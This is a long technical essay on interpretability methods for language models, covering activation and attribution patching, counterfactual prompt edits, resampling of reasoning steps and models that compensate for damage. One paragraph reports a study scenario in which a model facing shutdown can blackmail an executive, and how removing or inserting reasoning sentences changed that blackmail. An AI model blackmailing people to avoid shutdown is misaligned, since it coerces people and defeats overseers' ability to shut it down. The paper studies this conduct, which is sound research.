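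In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that a direction can pass this test even if the model doesn't normally use it. Their simplest example is a network that turns its input $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3 = x$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output, since $h_1$ varies with the input but has no connection to the output, and $h_2$ could affect the output but is always 0.

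Patching from an input of 5 into a run with an input of 1, along the diagonal $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. The difference in $h_1$ between the two runs has changed $h_2$, which is 0 in every ordinary run.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about two names. They patched in the opposite name order, with the aim of making the model choose the wrong name. Patching a whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, raising the logit difference by 8%. Patching one trained direction within that layer lowered it by 46.7%. When they dropped the part of the direction that the layer's output matrix maps to zero, the fall was only 13.5%, although patching the dropped part alone had no effect. A direction they found in the residual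 stream held up much better in a similar test, with falls of 140.7% before and 127.5% after. (A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name is now ahead on average.)

Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search co-wrote *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The paper rejects the word "illusion" and argues that the test would also reject directions that Makelov and colleagues accept. In the three-value network, the direction of $h_3$ should pass the test, but the part of it that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

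This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1, but the patching formula requires rescaling it to length 1. After rescaling, the output reaches 5, and both $h_3$ and the diagonal pass. Because the network has a single output, the two directions become the same once we drop the part that has no effect. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The direction in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves it. The warning is fair, but the logit difference in this experiment averaged about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is roughly 1.6 logits. They have a stronger criticism of a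 separate experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction would probably not work for any other pair.

The two groups agree that patching along these directions can change the output, and Wu and colleagues regard that as a discovery about the network's structure. But when Makelov and colleagues replaced all of the MLP layer's values with those from another real run, the answer did not move towards the other name. The layer might contain two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. An overseer who wants to know what carried a piece of evidence in an ordinary run should give more weight to this whole-layer result. Anyone who finds a promising direction should therefore patch the whole component too.

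A related problem arises when researchers edit the component where they located a behaviour and, as many have done, take the resulting change in behaviour as confirmation. Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that where patching located a fact did not predict where an edit would work. Edits could succeed even in layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest this may be because an edit can create a new route through a dormant direction.

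### Heads that respond to the amount of evidence

Evidence often consists of many items that support different answers. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) looked for attention heads that carry information about the balance between such items. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each B or C, followed by 50 copies of A, and asked it for one of two words, "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. They measured how the logit difference between the words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and called this change the count effect, $\Delta$.

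They scored sets of heads in two ways:

$$\text{removal} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{ablated}}|}{|\Delta|}, \qquad \text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{|\Delta - \Gamma|}{|\Delta|}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{ablated}}$ is the count effect that remains after zeroing the heads. $\Gamma$ is the change in the logit difference after replacing the heads' outputs with their average outputs from prompts with the other count. Li and colleagues selected heads separately for each order of the symbols.

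| Order of symbols | Heads selected (of 384) | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 97.4% |
| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 75.9% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Random sets of heads from the same layers removed only 2% to 7% of the effect.

Removal can be high when recovery is low, because damage alone can remove an effect. Suppose the logit difference is 2 with many Bs and 0 with few. An ablation that leaves it at 0.5 in both cases scores 100% for removal, even if the heads never carried the count. A high recovery score requires the heads' outputs to shift the answer by the right amount in the right direction. Recovery can also be high when removal is low. If either of two heads could supply the count, patching one might reproduce the effect, while zeroing one would leave the effect intact because the other still supplies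 the count. Li and colleagues therefore selected heads using both scores. Compared with a simpler method that chose the same number of heads, this improved recovery but somewhat reduced removal for all four orders.

The next experiment tested whether attention heads selected on symbolic prompts also matter for ordinary language. The model read sixteen reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. Each state's name appeared equally often, so counting words would not help. The model was right 77.2% of the time. Zeroing eight heads selected only on symbolic yes/no prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Zeroing random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, and zeroing heads selected on the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2 points.

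Some heads therefore influence both tasks, but they may help the model write "yes" or "no" rather than weigh the reports. Li and colleagues say that their results can't separate these possibilities. Two of their other findings suggest that the effect comes at least partly from writing the answer. Intervening on heads selected with "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the answer words were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Intervening on the selected heads at the symbols removed at most 5.9% of the effect. The heads mattered at the prompt's final position, by which point other components could already have done the counting.

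### Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut

Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation tested, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of heads at every position in a prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward pass. If $M$ is the metric, $a$ the activation and $\delta$ the change that the patch would make, the estimate is

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla_a M \cdot \delta .$$

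This is gradient times input applied to an internal activation, so it shares that method's weaknesses. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two ways it can make important components look unimportant. The gradient at the current activation may poorly predict the effect of the patched value, as with a saturated attention weight, or positive and negative effects may nearly cancel. They proposed a fix for each problem and a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected. In their tests, the original shortcut beat the other fast methods, and the corrected version did better still.

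Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term to the gradient approximation. This term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the activations and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output metric $M$. If $M = a^2$ and a patch changes $a$ from 1 to 3, the true effect is 8. The gradient gives $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the correction adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 2^2 = 4$. The second derivatives have to cover the whole network after the patched component. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between the curvature of a single neuron's own response and the curvature of the final output.

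A patch can be too large for one correction, so they also split it into five smaller steps. These are some of the average errors for the five most important components, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
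| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The single correction made Pythia's errors much worse. On factual recall, the kind of task most relevant to the Eiffel Tower question, errors stayed above 30% in all five models tested, even with five steps. An error can also lead researchers to exclude a component from further study. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, and the correction moved it up only to 12th.

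The accuracy of attribution patching also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) studied two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Wulff and Cangelosi corrupted the instructions, for example by changing "left" to "right", and compared attribution patching with exact patching on selected layers. The effects from the two methods had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5. When they reversed directions in π0.5's instructions, attribution patching predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change, but exact patching found a negative one. Researchers can still use attribution patching to choose what to patch, but they should check a sample of its scores, including low ones, against exact patching in the same model.

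### Consistency and specificity of circuits

Calling a set of high-scoring components the circuit for a task implies that roughly the same components matter across examples, and that they matter more for this task than for others. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both implications on six tasks and five models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used a fast approximation to patching to select the top 10% of units. They defined a task's circuit as the units selected in at least half of the examples.

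| | Heads and MLP layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by zeroing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific to a task, while circuits of neurons were specific but inconsistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which sent most of its attention to an attention sink. These shared components may do work that any prompt requires.

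A second approximation method gave the same broad contrast but selected different components. The two methods' circuits for a given task shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either, whereas the first method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Li and Subramani found these circuits with approximations, and exact patching might give more stable ones. But a researcher who finds a circuit for taking dates from passages should test whether disabling it also harms unrelated tasks before calling it the circuit for using evidence.

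### Isolating the evidence

Patching shows which internal states carry a difference between two inputs. It supports a claim about a piece of evidence only if the inputs differ in that evidence alone. Suppose the corrupted Eiffel Tower prompt omits the passage. A head that restores "1889" might carry the date from the passage, or it might carry only the mentions of Paris and ironwork, which could lead the model to recall the date from memory. If the corrupted prompt asks about the Statue of Liberty, the two runs also differ in what the model remembers about each monument.

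Changing only "1889" to "1887" in the passage is much better. The question is the same in both runs, so any difference between their activations must come from the changed date. If patching in a state restores "1889", that state therefore carries an effect of the date in the passage, though possibly an indirect one. For example, an early state could signal that the passage agrees with the model's memory, and later layers could then supply the remembered date. The same reasoning applies when the output is the model's choice of source to cite.

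Even this pair can't show how a passage contributed if the model would have answered "1889" anyway. Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 with the original passage and 2.9 with the altered one. Because the gap is only 0.1, a patch that shifts the logit difference by 0.1 for some unrelated reason gets a score of 1. An experimenter should check whether changing the date changes the answer before tracing the date's effect through the model.

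## Editing the evidence and watching the answer

Changing the date in a passage and checking whether the answer changes is itself a way to measure what evidence a model used. The experimenter only has to edit the prompt and run the model again, without access to the model's internals. Researchers often use the result as the standard for judging methods that do examine the internals.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. They had already run the edited prompt to find the right answer. Some agents could also use one of three tools that interpret a model's activations, for instance by describing them in words, but none of the tools improved the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the agents use activation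 patching, because intervening on the model would have been close to running the edited prompt.

### Deletion, substitution and paraphrase

Let $s$ be the original source, $s'$ the edited version and $A$ the original answer. With the rest of the prompt fixed, the effect of the edit is

$$p(A \mid s) - p(A \mid s').$$

What this number means depends on the kind of edit.

| Edit | Sentence in the Eiffel Tower passage | What the edit tests |
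|---|---|---|
| None | "The tower opened to visitors in May 1889." | – |
| Deletion | – | Whether the model needed the sentence |
| Substitution | "The tower opened to visitors in May 1899." | Whether the answer follows the date in the sentence |
| Paraphrase | "Visitors could first enter the tower in May 1889." | Whether rewording alone changes the answer, which it shouldn't |

Deletion and substitution can give opposite results. If the model would have recalled "1889" without the sentence, deleting the sentence changes nothing, but replacing its date with "1899" may still lead the model to answer "1899". If the sentence only helps the model recall the date from memory, deleting it lowers the probability of "1889", but changing the date may have no effect.

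With a substitution, it helps to track the probability of the new answer as well as the old one. If the probability of "1889" falls from 0.98 to 0.40 and that of "1899" rises to 0.55, the answer is changing to match the passage. If "1899" stays near zero, the edit has only made the model less confident in "1889".

### The control edit

An experimenter changes the key fact in 100 prompts, and the answer changes in 30. Paraphrasing the same passages without altering any facts changes the answer in 12. Rewording alone changes about 12% of answers, which leaves 30 − 12 = 18 percentage points attributable to content.

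The subtraction doesn't show which 18 answers depended on content. It is also imprecise with so few prompts, and the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 29 points if we treat the two sets of runs as independent. Counting only the answers that changed to the substituted fact is a stricter test, since a paraphrase would rarely produce that particular answer.

A control edit can account for nearly all of an apparent effect. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. Without the second figure, an auditor might have reported that the model was sensitive to gender. Yang and colleagues call every edit a compound treatment, because it changes both a fact and the words that express it.

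The control should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. On one triage question, paraphrases that altered 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues used paraphrases of matched length to re-examine a published study of medical triage, and only 5 of 120 tests found a significant effect of gender or writing style. The method can detect large effects, since swapping the gender changed the smaller model's answer 87% of the time when they asked "Is this patient male?" But the null results don't show that gender had no influence, because there were only 100 patient descriptions and a paraphrase that accidentally alters the meaning makes a real effect harder to detect.

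Counting changed answers can also miss small effects. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B classified people as professors or nurses from their biographies. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. Most answers were too far from the decision boundary for a shift of that size to change them.

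Whether an edit is neutral depends on the question. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) uses swaps such as "said" for "stated", "Monday" for "Tuesday" and "two" for "three" as controls. If the question were what day something happened or how many people were involved, the last two swaps would change the evidence.

### Sampling noise and long answers

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and an answer that changes after an edit might have changed anyway. If the answer is a single token, the experimenter can avoid this problem by comparing its probability before and after the edit. For a long answer, the probability of the exact wording is of little use, because the model could express the same claim in many ways and a different early word can change everything after it. The experimenter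 instead has to generate many answers to each version of the prompt and count how often the claim appears.

Karvonen and colleagues generated 30 responses per prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program in which `randomNum(10, 2)` returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. When the function's parameters were named `max` and `min`, the model wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. After an edit renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made that error in 1 of 30.

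An edit's effect is often hard to distinguish from sampling noise. With 30 responses to each version of the input, and the behaviour appearing in about half of them, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues therefore counted an edit as changing the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and as leaving it unchanged only if the rate moved by at most 15. They also dropped edits that changed several things at once and edits whose effect disappeared when an agent reimplemented them from a description.

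Generating more answers doesn't remove the need for a paraphrase control. In Yang and colleagues' triage experiments, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model had effects larger than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14, the effect was not significantly larger than that of paraphrasing.

### Who writes the edit

Early work relied on people to edit the text. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews with one aspect of the meal changed, so that "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Their edits turned 2,299 reviews into 15,089 texts. The difference between a classifier's outputs on two versions of a review is called the individual causal concept effect. Abraham and colleagues scored explanation methods on how well they predicted this effect, and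 most did no better than a simple baseline that used the classifier's output on another real review with the desired combination of ratings.

In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the edits. They told it to change one concept and hold fixed its confounders, the other concepts that could distort the comparison. Its edits predicted the effects of the human-written edits very well.

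That success did not carry over to a harder benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which specifies how the facts in a text depend on one another. In its model of job applications, gender influences education and work experience, which influence the candidate's rating. To change a candidate's gender, Toker and colleagues recalculated everything that depended on it and had GPT-4o rewrite the application from the new facts, with the same persona and template. Judged against these rewrites, a language model's edits got the order of two effects right only about 49% of the time. The best method, which looked up similar existing texts, was right 74% of the time. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they are good at imitating how people edit short reviews.

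The two benchmarks differ over what it means to keep everything else fixed. Changing only "1889" to "1899" isolates the date, but the passage may still connect the opening with the World's Fair of 1889. If everything that depends on the date changes too, the passage is coherent, but any of the changes could have affected the answer. The narrow edit is better for testing whether the model used one sentence, as long as the rest of the passage doesn't reveal the original date.

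### Keeping the response fixed

Researchers can also study long answers without generating new ones. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) had models judge whether the writer of an online post had behaved badly. One version of the prompt included the user's opinion that the writer was in the wrong, and the other left it out. They placed the same finished response after each prompt and compared the model's next-token probabilities at every position. This can reveal shifts too small to change the words the model samples.

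To find where the opinion had its effect, they trained a small network to make the probabilities under one prompt match those under the other by adding a vector to the residual stream at each position in a middle layer. They scored the added vectors with integrated gradients, then removed some of them one at a time to check the scores. The median rank correlation between a vector's score and the effect of removing it was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Using only the vector's length as the score gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53.

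High scores fell mostly on the wording of the question and on whitespace and punctuation. Im and colleagues then patched activations from the other prompt into the original models at those positions. This closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek, much more than patching random positions did. The gradients had therefore identified positions that mattered, but most of the opinion's effect remained unexplained.

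The control prompt omits the opinion, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the opinion's content from the effect of having an extra sentence. Fixing the response also hides any influence the opinion already had on its wording. If the user's opinion led the model to begin with "The writer overreacted", that sentence follows both prompts. The probabilities of the later words may be almost identical, even though the opinion led to the verdict.

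### Resampling steps of reasoning

Letting the model write the rest again captures this indirect influence. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and each sentence becomes part of the input for what follows. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of a sentence $S$ by cutting the reasoning off just before it and letting the model continue 100 times. They compared the final answers with those from 100 continuations that kept $S$. If the model replaced $S$ with a sentence $T$ that meant much the same thing, the run revealed little, so they used only runs in which the meaning differed:

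$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A \mid T \text{ in place of } S,\ T \not\approx S)\ \big\|\ p(A \mid S)\,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the final answer, and $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits and was on course to answer 20, overlooking a leading zero. In its thirteenth sentence, it proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to 419,430 and the correct answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. An older test, which forces the model to answer immediately after each sentence, did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across ten maths problems, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt had larger effects than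 calculations, which often follow more or less automatically from a plan.

A model can also bring back an idea after the experimenter removes it. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out. In a scenario where a model facing shutdown can blackmail an executive, removing statements about self-preservation in this way hardly affected what the models did, while removing plans had a larger effect.

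Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other reasoning had average effects close to zero. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail. An edit that doesn't fit its surroundings can therefore make a model seem less responsive than it is.

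### Responsiveness and origin

If the model answers "1899" after the edit, and the controls rule out rewording and sampling noise, the original "1889" may still have come from the model's memory. The model could compare the passage with its memory, answer from memory if they agree and follow the passage if they don't. A model that always copies the date from the passage would give the same answers. The same ambiguity can arise in citation tests that plant false details in a source and in experiments that add a hint to a question.

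| Date in the passage | Model that copies | Model that compares |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | "1889", from the passage | "1889", from memory |
| 1899 | "1899", from the passage | "1899", from the passage |

Trying more dates won't help, because every date except 1889 conflicts with memory. The edit has changed how the second model finds its answer.

Some evidence suggests that conflicts change how models work. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) used the thought-anchor method to study reasoning from false premises. The most influential steps were recalling facts and managing uncertainty, but when the prompt had the model first acknowledge that the premises were counterfactual, planning and calculation became the most influential. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise followed by a yes-or-no question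 about cause and effect. Accuracy was at least 90% when the premise agreed with common knowledge, but close to the 50% expected from guessing when it conflicted. Sometimes the models ignored the premise, and sometimes they followed it too literally. These studies used hypothetical puzzles rather than retrieved passages, but they show that a model's behaviour under conflict may not predict its behaviour without one.

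An implausible edit can cause the opposite mistake, making it seem that a model ignored a passage it actually used. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) replaced answers in Wikipedia passages with others of the same type. One altered passage had Brazil, instead of Ukraine, bordering Poland and Belarus. A model trained only on ordinary passages gave the passage's answer 79.3% of the time with the originals and 66.8% with the altered versions. It may have produced some of the original answers from memory, or it may have used the original passages but not the altered ones because they were implausible. A model that doesn't accept an edited passage saying the Eiffel Tower opened in 1350 may still have used the original passage, which gave the date as 1889.

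The edit may also change something associated with the fact. A new name can be more famous than the old one or have different associations. Neeman and colleagues trained another model to give two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. Asked about a man on *Keeping Up with the Kardashians*, it answered Scott Disick from memory. When they changed the name in the passage from Jonathan Cheban to Jason Momoa, its answer from memory became Kanye West. Neither Disick nor West appeared in the passage, so editing a passage can change an answer that the model didn't take from it.

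A successful substitution shows that the answer responds to the source, even when it doesn't show where the original answer came from, and some claims require only that. If a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates the document its chatbot retrieves, customers need the chatbot's answer to change too. The copying model and the comparing model would both pass that test. Zhou and colleagues' point about second opinions also depends on responsiveness, because a model that would have repeated any date in the passage can't confirm the date, even if this particular "1889" came from memory. These conclusions hold only for edits like the ones tested, since a model that accepts 1899 may still reject 1350.

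To claim that the passage produced the original answer, we need evidence about the run with the original passage. For the same reason, edits are a limited standard for judging internal measures. A method that correctly traced the comparing model's "1889" to memory would attribute little of that answer to the passage's date, and a benchmark based on substitutions would count this as an error.

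## Redundant evidence and models that compensate for damage

In the Eiffel Tower case, the passage states the date and the model also remembers it. Such cases are probably common, because people often ask about things that the training data cover, and they are where the measures disagree most. The toy score used earlier for integrated gradients shows why. Let $m = 1$ if the model remembers the date and $d = 1$ if the passage (the document) states it, and let the score for "1889" be

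$$y = \min(1,\, m + d).$$

Either memory or the passage is enough for the full score, and having both adds nothing. The table compares this with two other ways of combining them. In all three, both are present ($m = d = 1$) and the score is 1. With neither, it would be 0. Memory and passage play the same role, so each number outside the last row applies to both.

| Measure | Either is enough: $\min(1, m+d)$ | Each adds half: $(m+d)/2$ | Both are needed: $\max(0, m+d-1)$ |
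|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Disrupting patch, with values from (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Restoring patch, into (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removing both together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the passages' contributions add up, all the individual scores agree. When either passage is enough, leave-one-out correctly shows that the model could do without the one removed, and the restoring patch correctly shows that the one restored is enough on its own. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give 0.5 in every column, so they can't distinguish a passage the model could do without from one it needed.

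The Shapley value averages a source's effect over every order in which an experimenter could add the sources. With $n$ sources in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the sources in $S$ are present, source $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

In the toy score, the two sources can be added in two orders. Whichever comes first gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 0.5. The result depends on what counts as one source. If the search returns four passages that all state the date, the memory and each passage get 0.2, so the passages get 0.8 in total. If we treat the passages as a single source, they get 0.5, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed.

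As with the copying and comparing models in the previous section, changing the passage's date to "1899" shows which source has priority when the two conflict, but not how much each contributed to the answer when they agreed.

### When one cause keeps another idle

In the toy score, memory and passage act at the same time. A model might instead have a backup, $b$, that supplies the remembered date only if the passage does not:

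$$b = m \text{ and not } d, \qquad y = d \text{ or } b.$$

When the passage and memory are both available, $d = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the model used the passage. If we delete the passage, the backup switches on and $y$ stays at 1, so leave-one-out gives the passage a score of 0. But if we delete the passage while holding $b$ at 0, its value in the original run, $y$ falls to 0. No similar test shows an effect of memory, because $y$ is 1 whenever the passage is present.

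Philosophers call this preemption, and they call the case where both causes act at once overdetermination. Switching $m$ and $d$ on and off gives the same four results in both cases, since $y$ is 0 only when both are missing. An experimenter who only adds or removes these two sources and records the answer therefore can't distinguish the two cases, and has to look at $b$ as well.

Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, discuss the same structure in their account of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we record only who threw and whether the bottle broke, we can't tell which throw broke it. Under their account, Suzy's throw is the only cause once we also record whose rock hit the bottle. They conclude that to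 show which of two candidates was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which one it was. In a murder trial, that variable might be the side on which the bullet entered.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified the definition. $X$ is an actual cause of $Y$ if it meets three conditions:

1. $X$ and $Y$ both happened.
2. For some set of other variables (possibly empty), if we hold them at their actual values and change $X$, then $Y$ does not happen.
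3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. We apply the same test when we hold $b$ at 0 and delete the passage.

Holding things fixed can also mislead. In one of Halpern's examples, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, although the tracks rejoin further on and the train would have arrived either way. If we hold fixed the fact that the train was not on the left track and then set the switch to the left, the train is on neither track and never arrives, so the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern responds by discounting situations that are less normal than the actual one. A similar problem could arise in a network where one head determines which of two later heads copies the date. Freezing the idle head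 and then changing the first one could leave neither later head copying the date, a state that might never occur in normal operation.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. A few attention heads normally copy the right name to the output. When the researchers disabled those heads, other heads that don't normally copy the name on this task began to do so. The researchers called these backup heads and suspected that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, had produced them.

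McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They compared each layer's total effect with its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the answer's logit when the experimenter replaces the layer's output and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change from the same replacement when all other components keep their original outputs. In the example with the backup, the passage has a total effect of 0, but an effect of 1 if we hold $b$ fixed.

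The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. McGrath and colleagues replaced each layer's output with that layer's outputs on 15 other prompts. They expected the total effect of a replacement to be at least as large as its direct effect, because damage can spread to later layers, but the total effect was smaller for most layers and prompts.

Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. In one example, layer 20 partly replaced layer 18's contribution. Late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the leading answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how much later layers compensated. The prompts contained no passages,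 so the experiment shows that recall from memory can survive damage, but it doesn't show how memory and a passage interact.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. On average, the rest of the model compensated only partly for the missing head, and the amount varied widely between tokens. Ablating the same head could remove its whole contribution on one token and improve the model's performance on another.

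Rushing and Nanda also question whether "backup" is the right description. The backup heads in GPT-2 copy names in other kinds of text, and they also copied names in the Mary and John sentences when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the usual heads receive. They may be ordinary heads that do a job if no earlier head has done it. On this view, preemption is part of how the model normally works, and the model isn't responding to damage. But the evidence is mixed, since some common types of head don't seem to have substitutes.

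### Compensation without a backup

A head can have a small total effect even when no other component takes over after its removal. Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit of "1889" and this causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Zeroing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect is 1, but 0.3 better measures its contribution to the answer because the neuron cancels the rest.

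This kind of cancellation seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that adjacent layers in five of seven model families tended to write partly opposing vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions). When they intervened on one layer, the next adjusted its correction to match. Numbers, dates and punctuation were among the tokens with the most corrections, so direct effects may be particularly misleading for an answer like "1889". GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, did not show this pattern, so the two phenomena are probably separate.

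Another source of apparent repair is the rescaling step before the model computes its logits, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, $S'$, and everything that remains counts for more. Rushing and Nanda give the change in the answer's logit, when no other component responds, as

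$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0, and $S/S' = 1.02$, the change is $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest, though they warn against treating the figure as precise. For one head they examined closely, removing it made $S$ smaller on 91% of these tokens with resampling and on all of them with zeroing.

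### Redundancy inside one attention head

A single head can also hide redundancy. Suppose the search returns two passages with the date and one without it. A head gives each date a weight of 0.5 and the third passage a weight of 0. If the values at the three positions are 1, 1 and 0, the head writes $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) uses these numbers to show that when an experimenter removes one date's attention score, softmax moves the lost weight to the other date. The head therefore still writes 1 unless the experimenter removes both scores.

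The gradient is zero for the same reason. If the answer's logit $z$ rises at the same rate $c$ with the weight on either date, its derivative with respect to the first date's score is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_1} = s_1\big(c\,(1 - s_1) - c\,s_2\big) = 0.5\,(0.5c - 0.5c) = 0,$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two weights. Raising one score takes weight from an equally useful position. The gradient still reaches both dates through their value vectors, but none reaches the queries and keys that led the head to attend to them.

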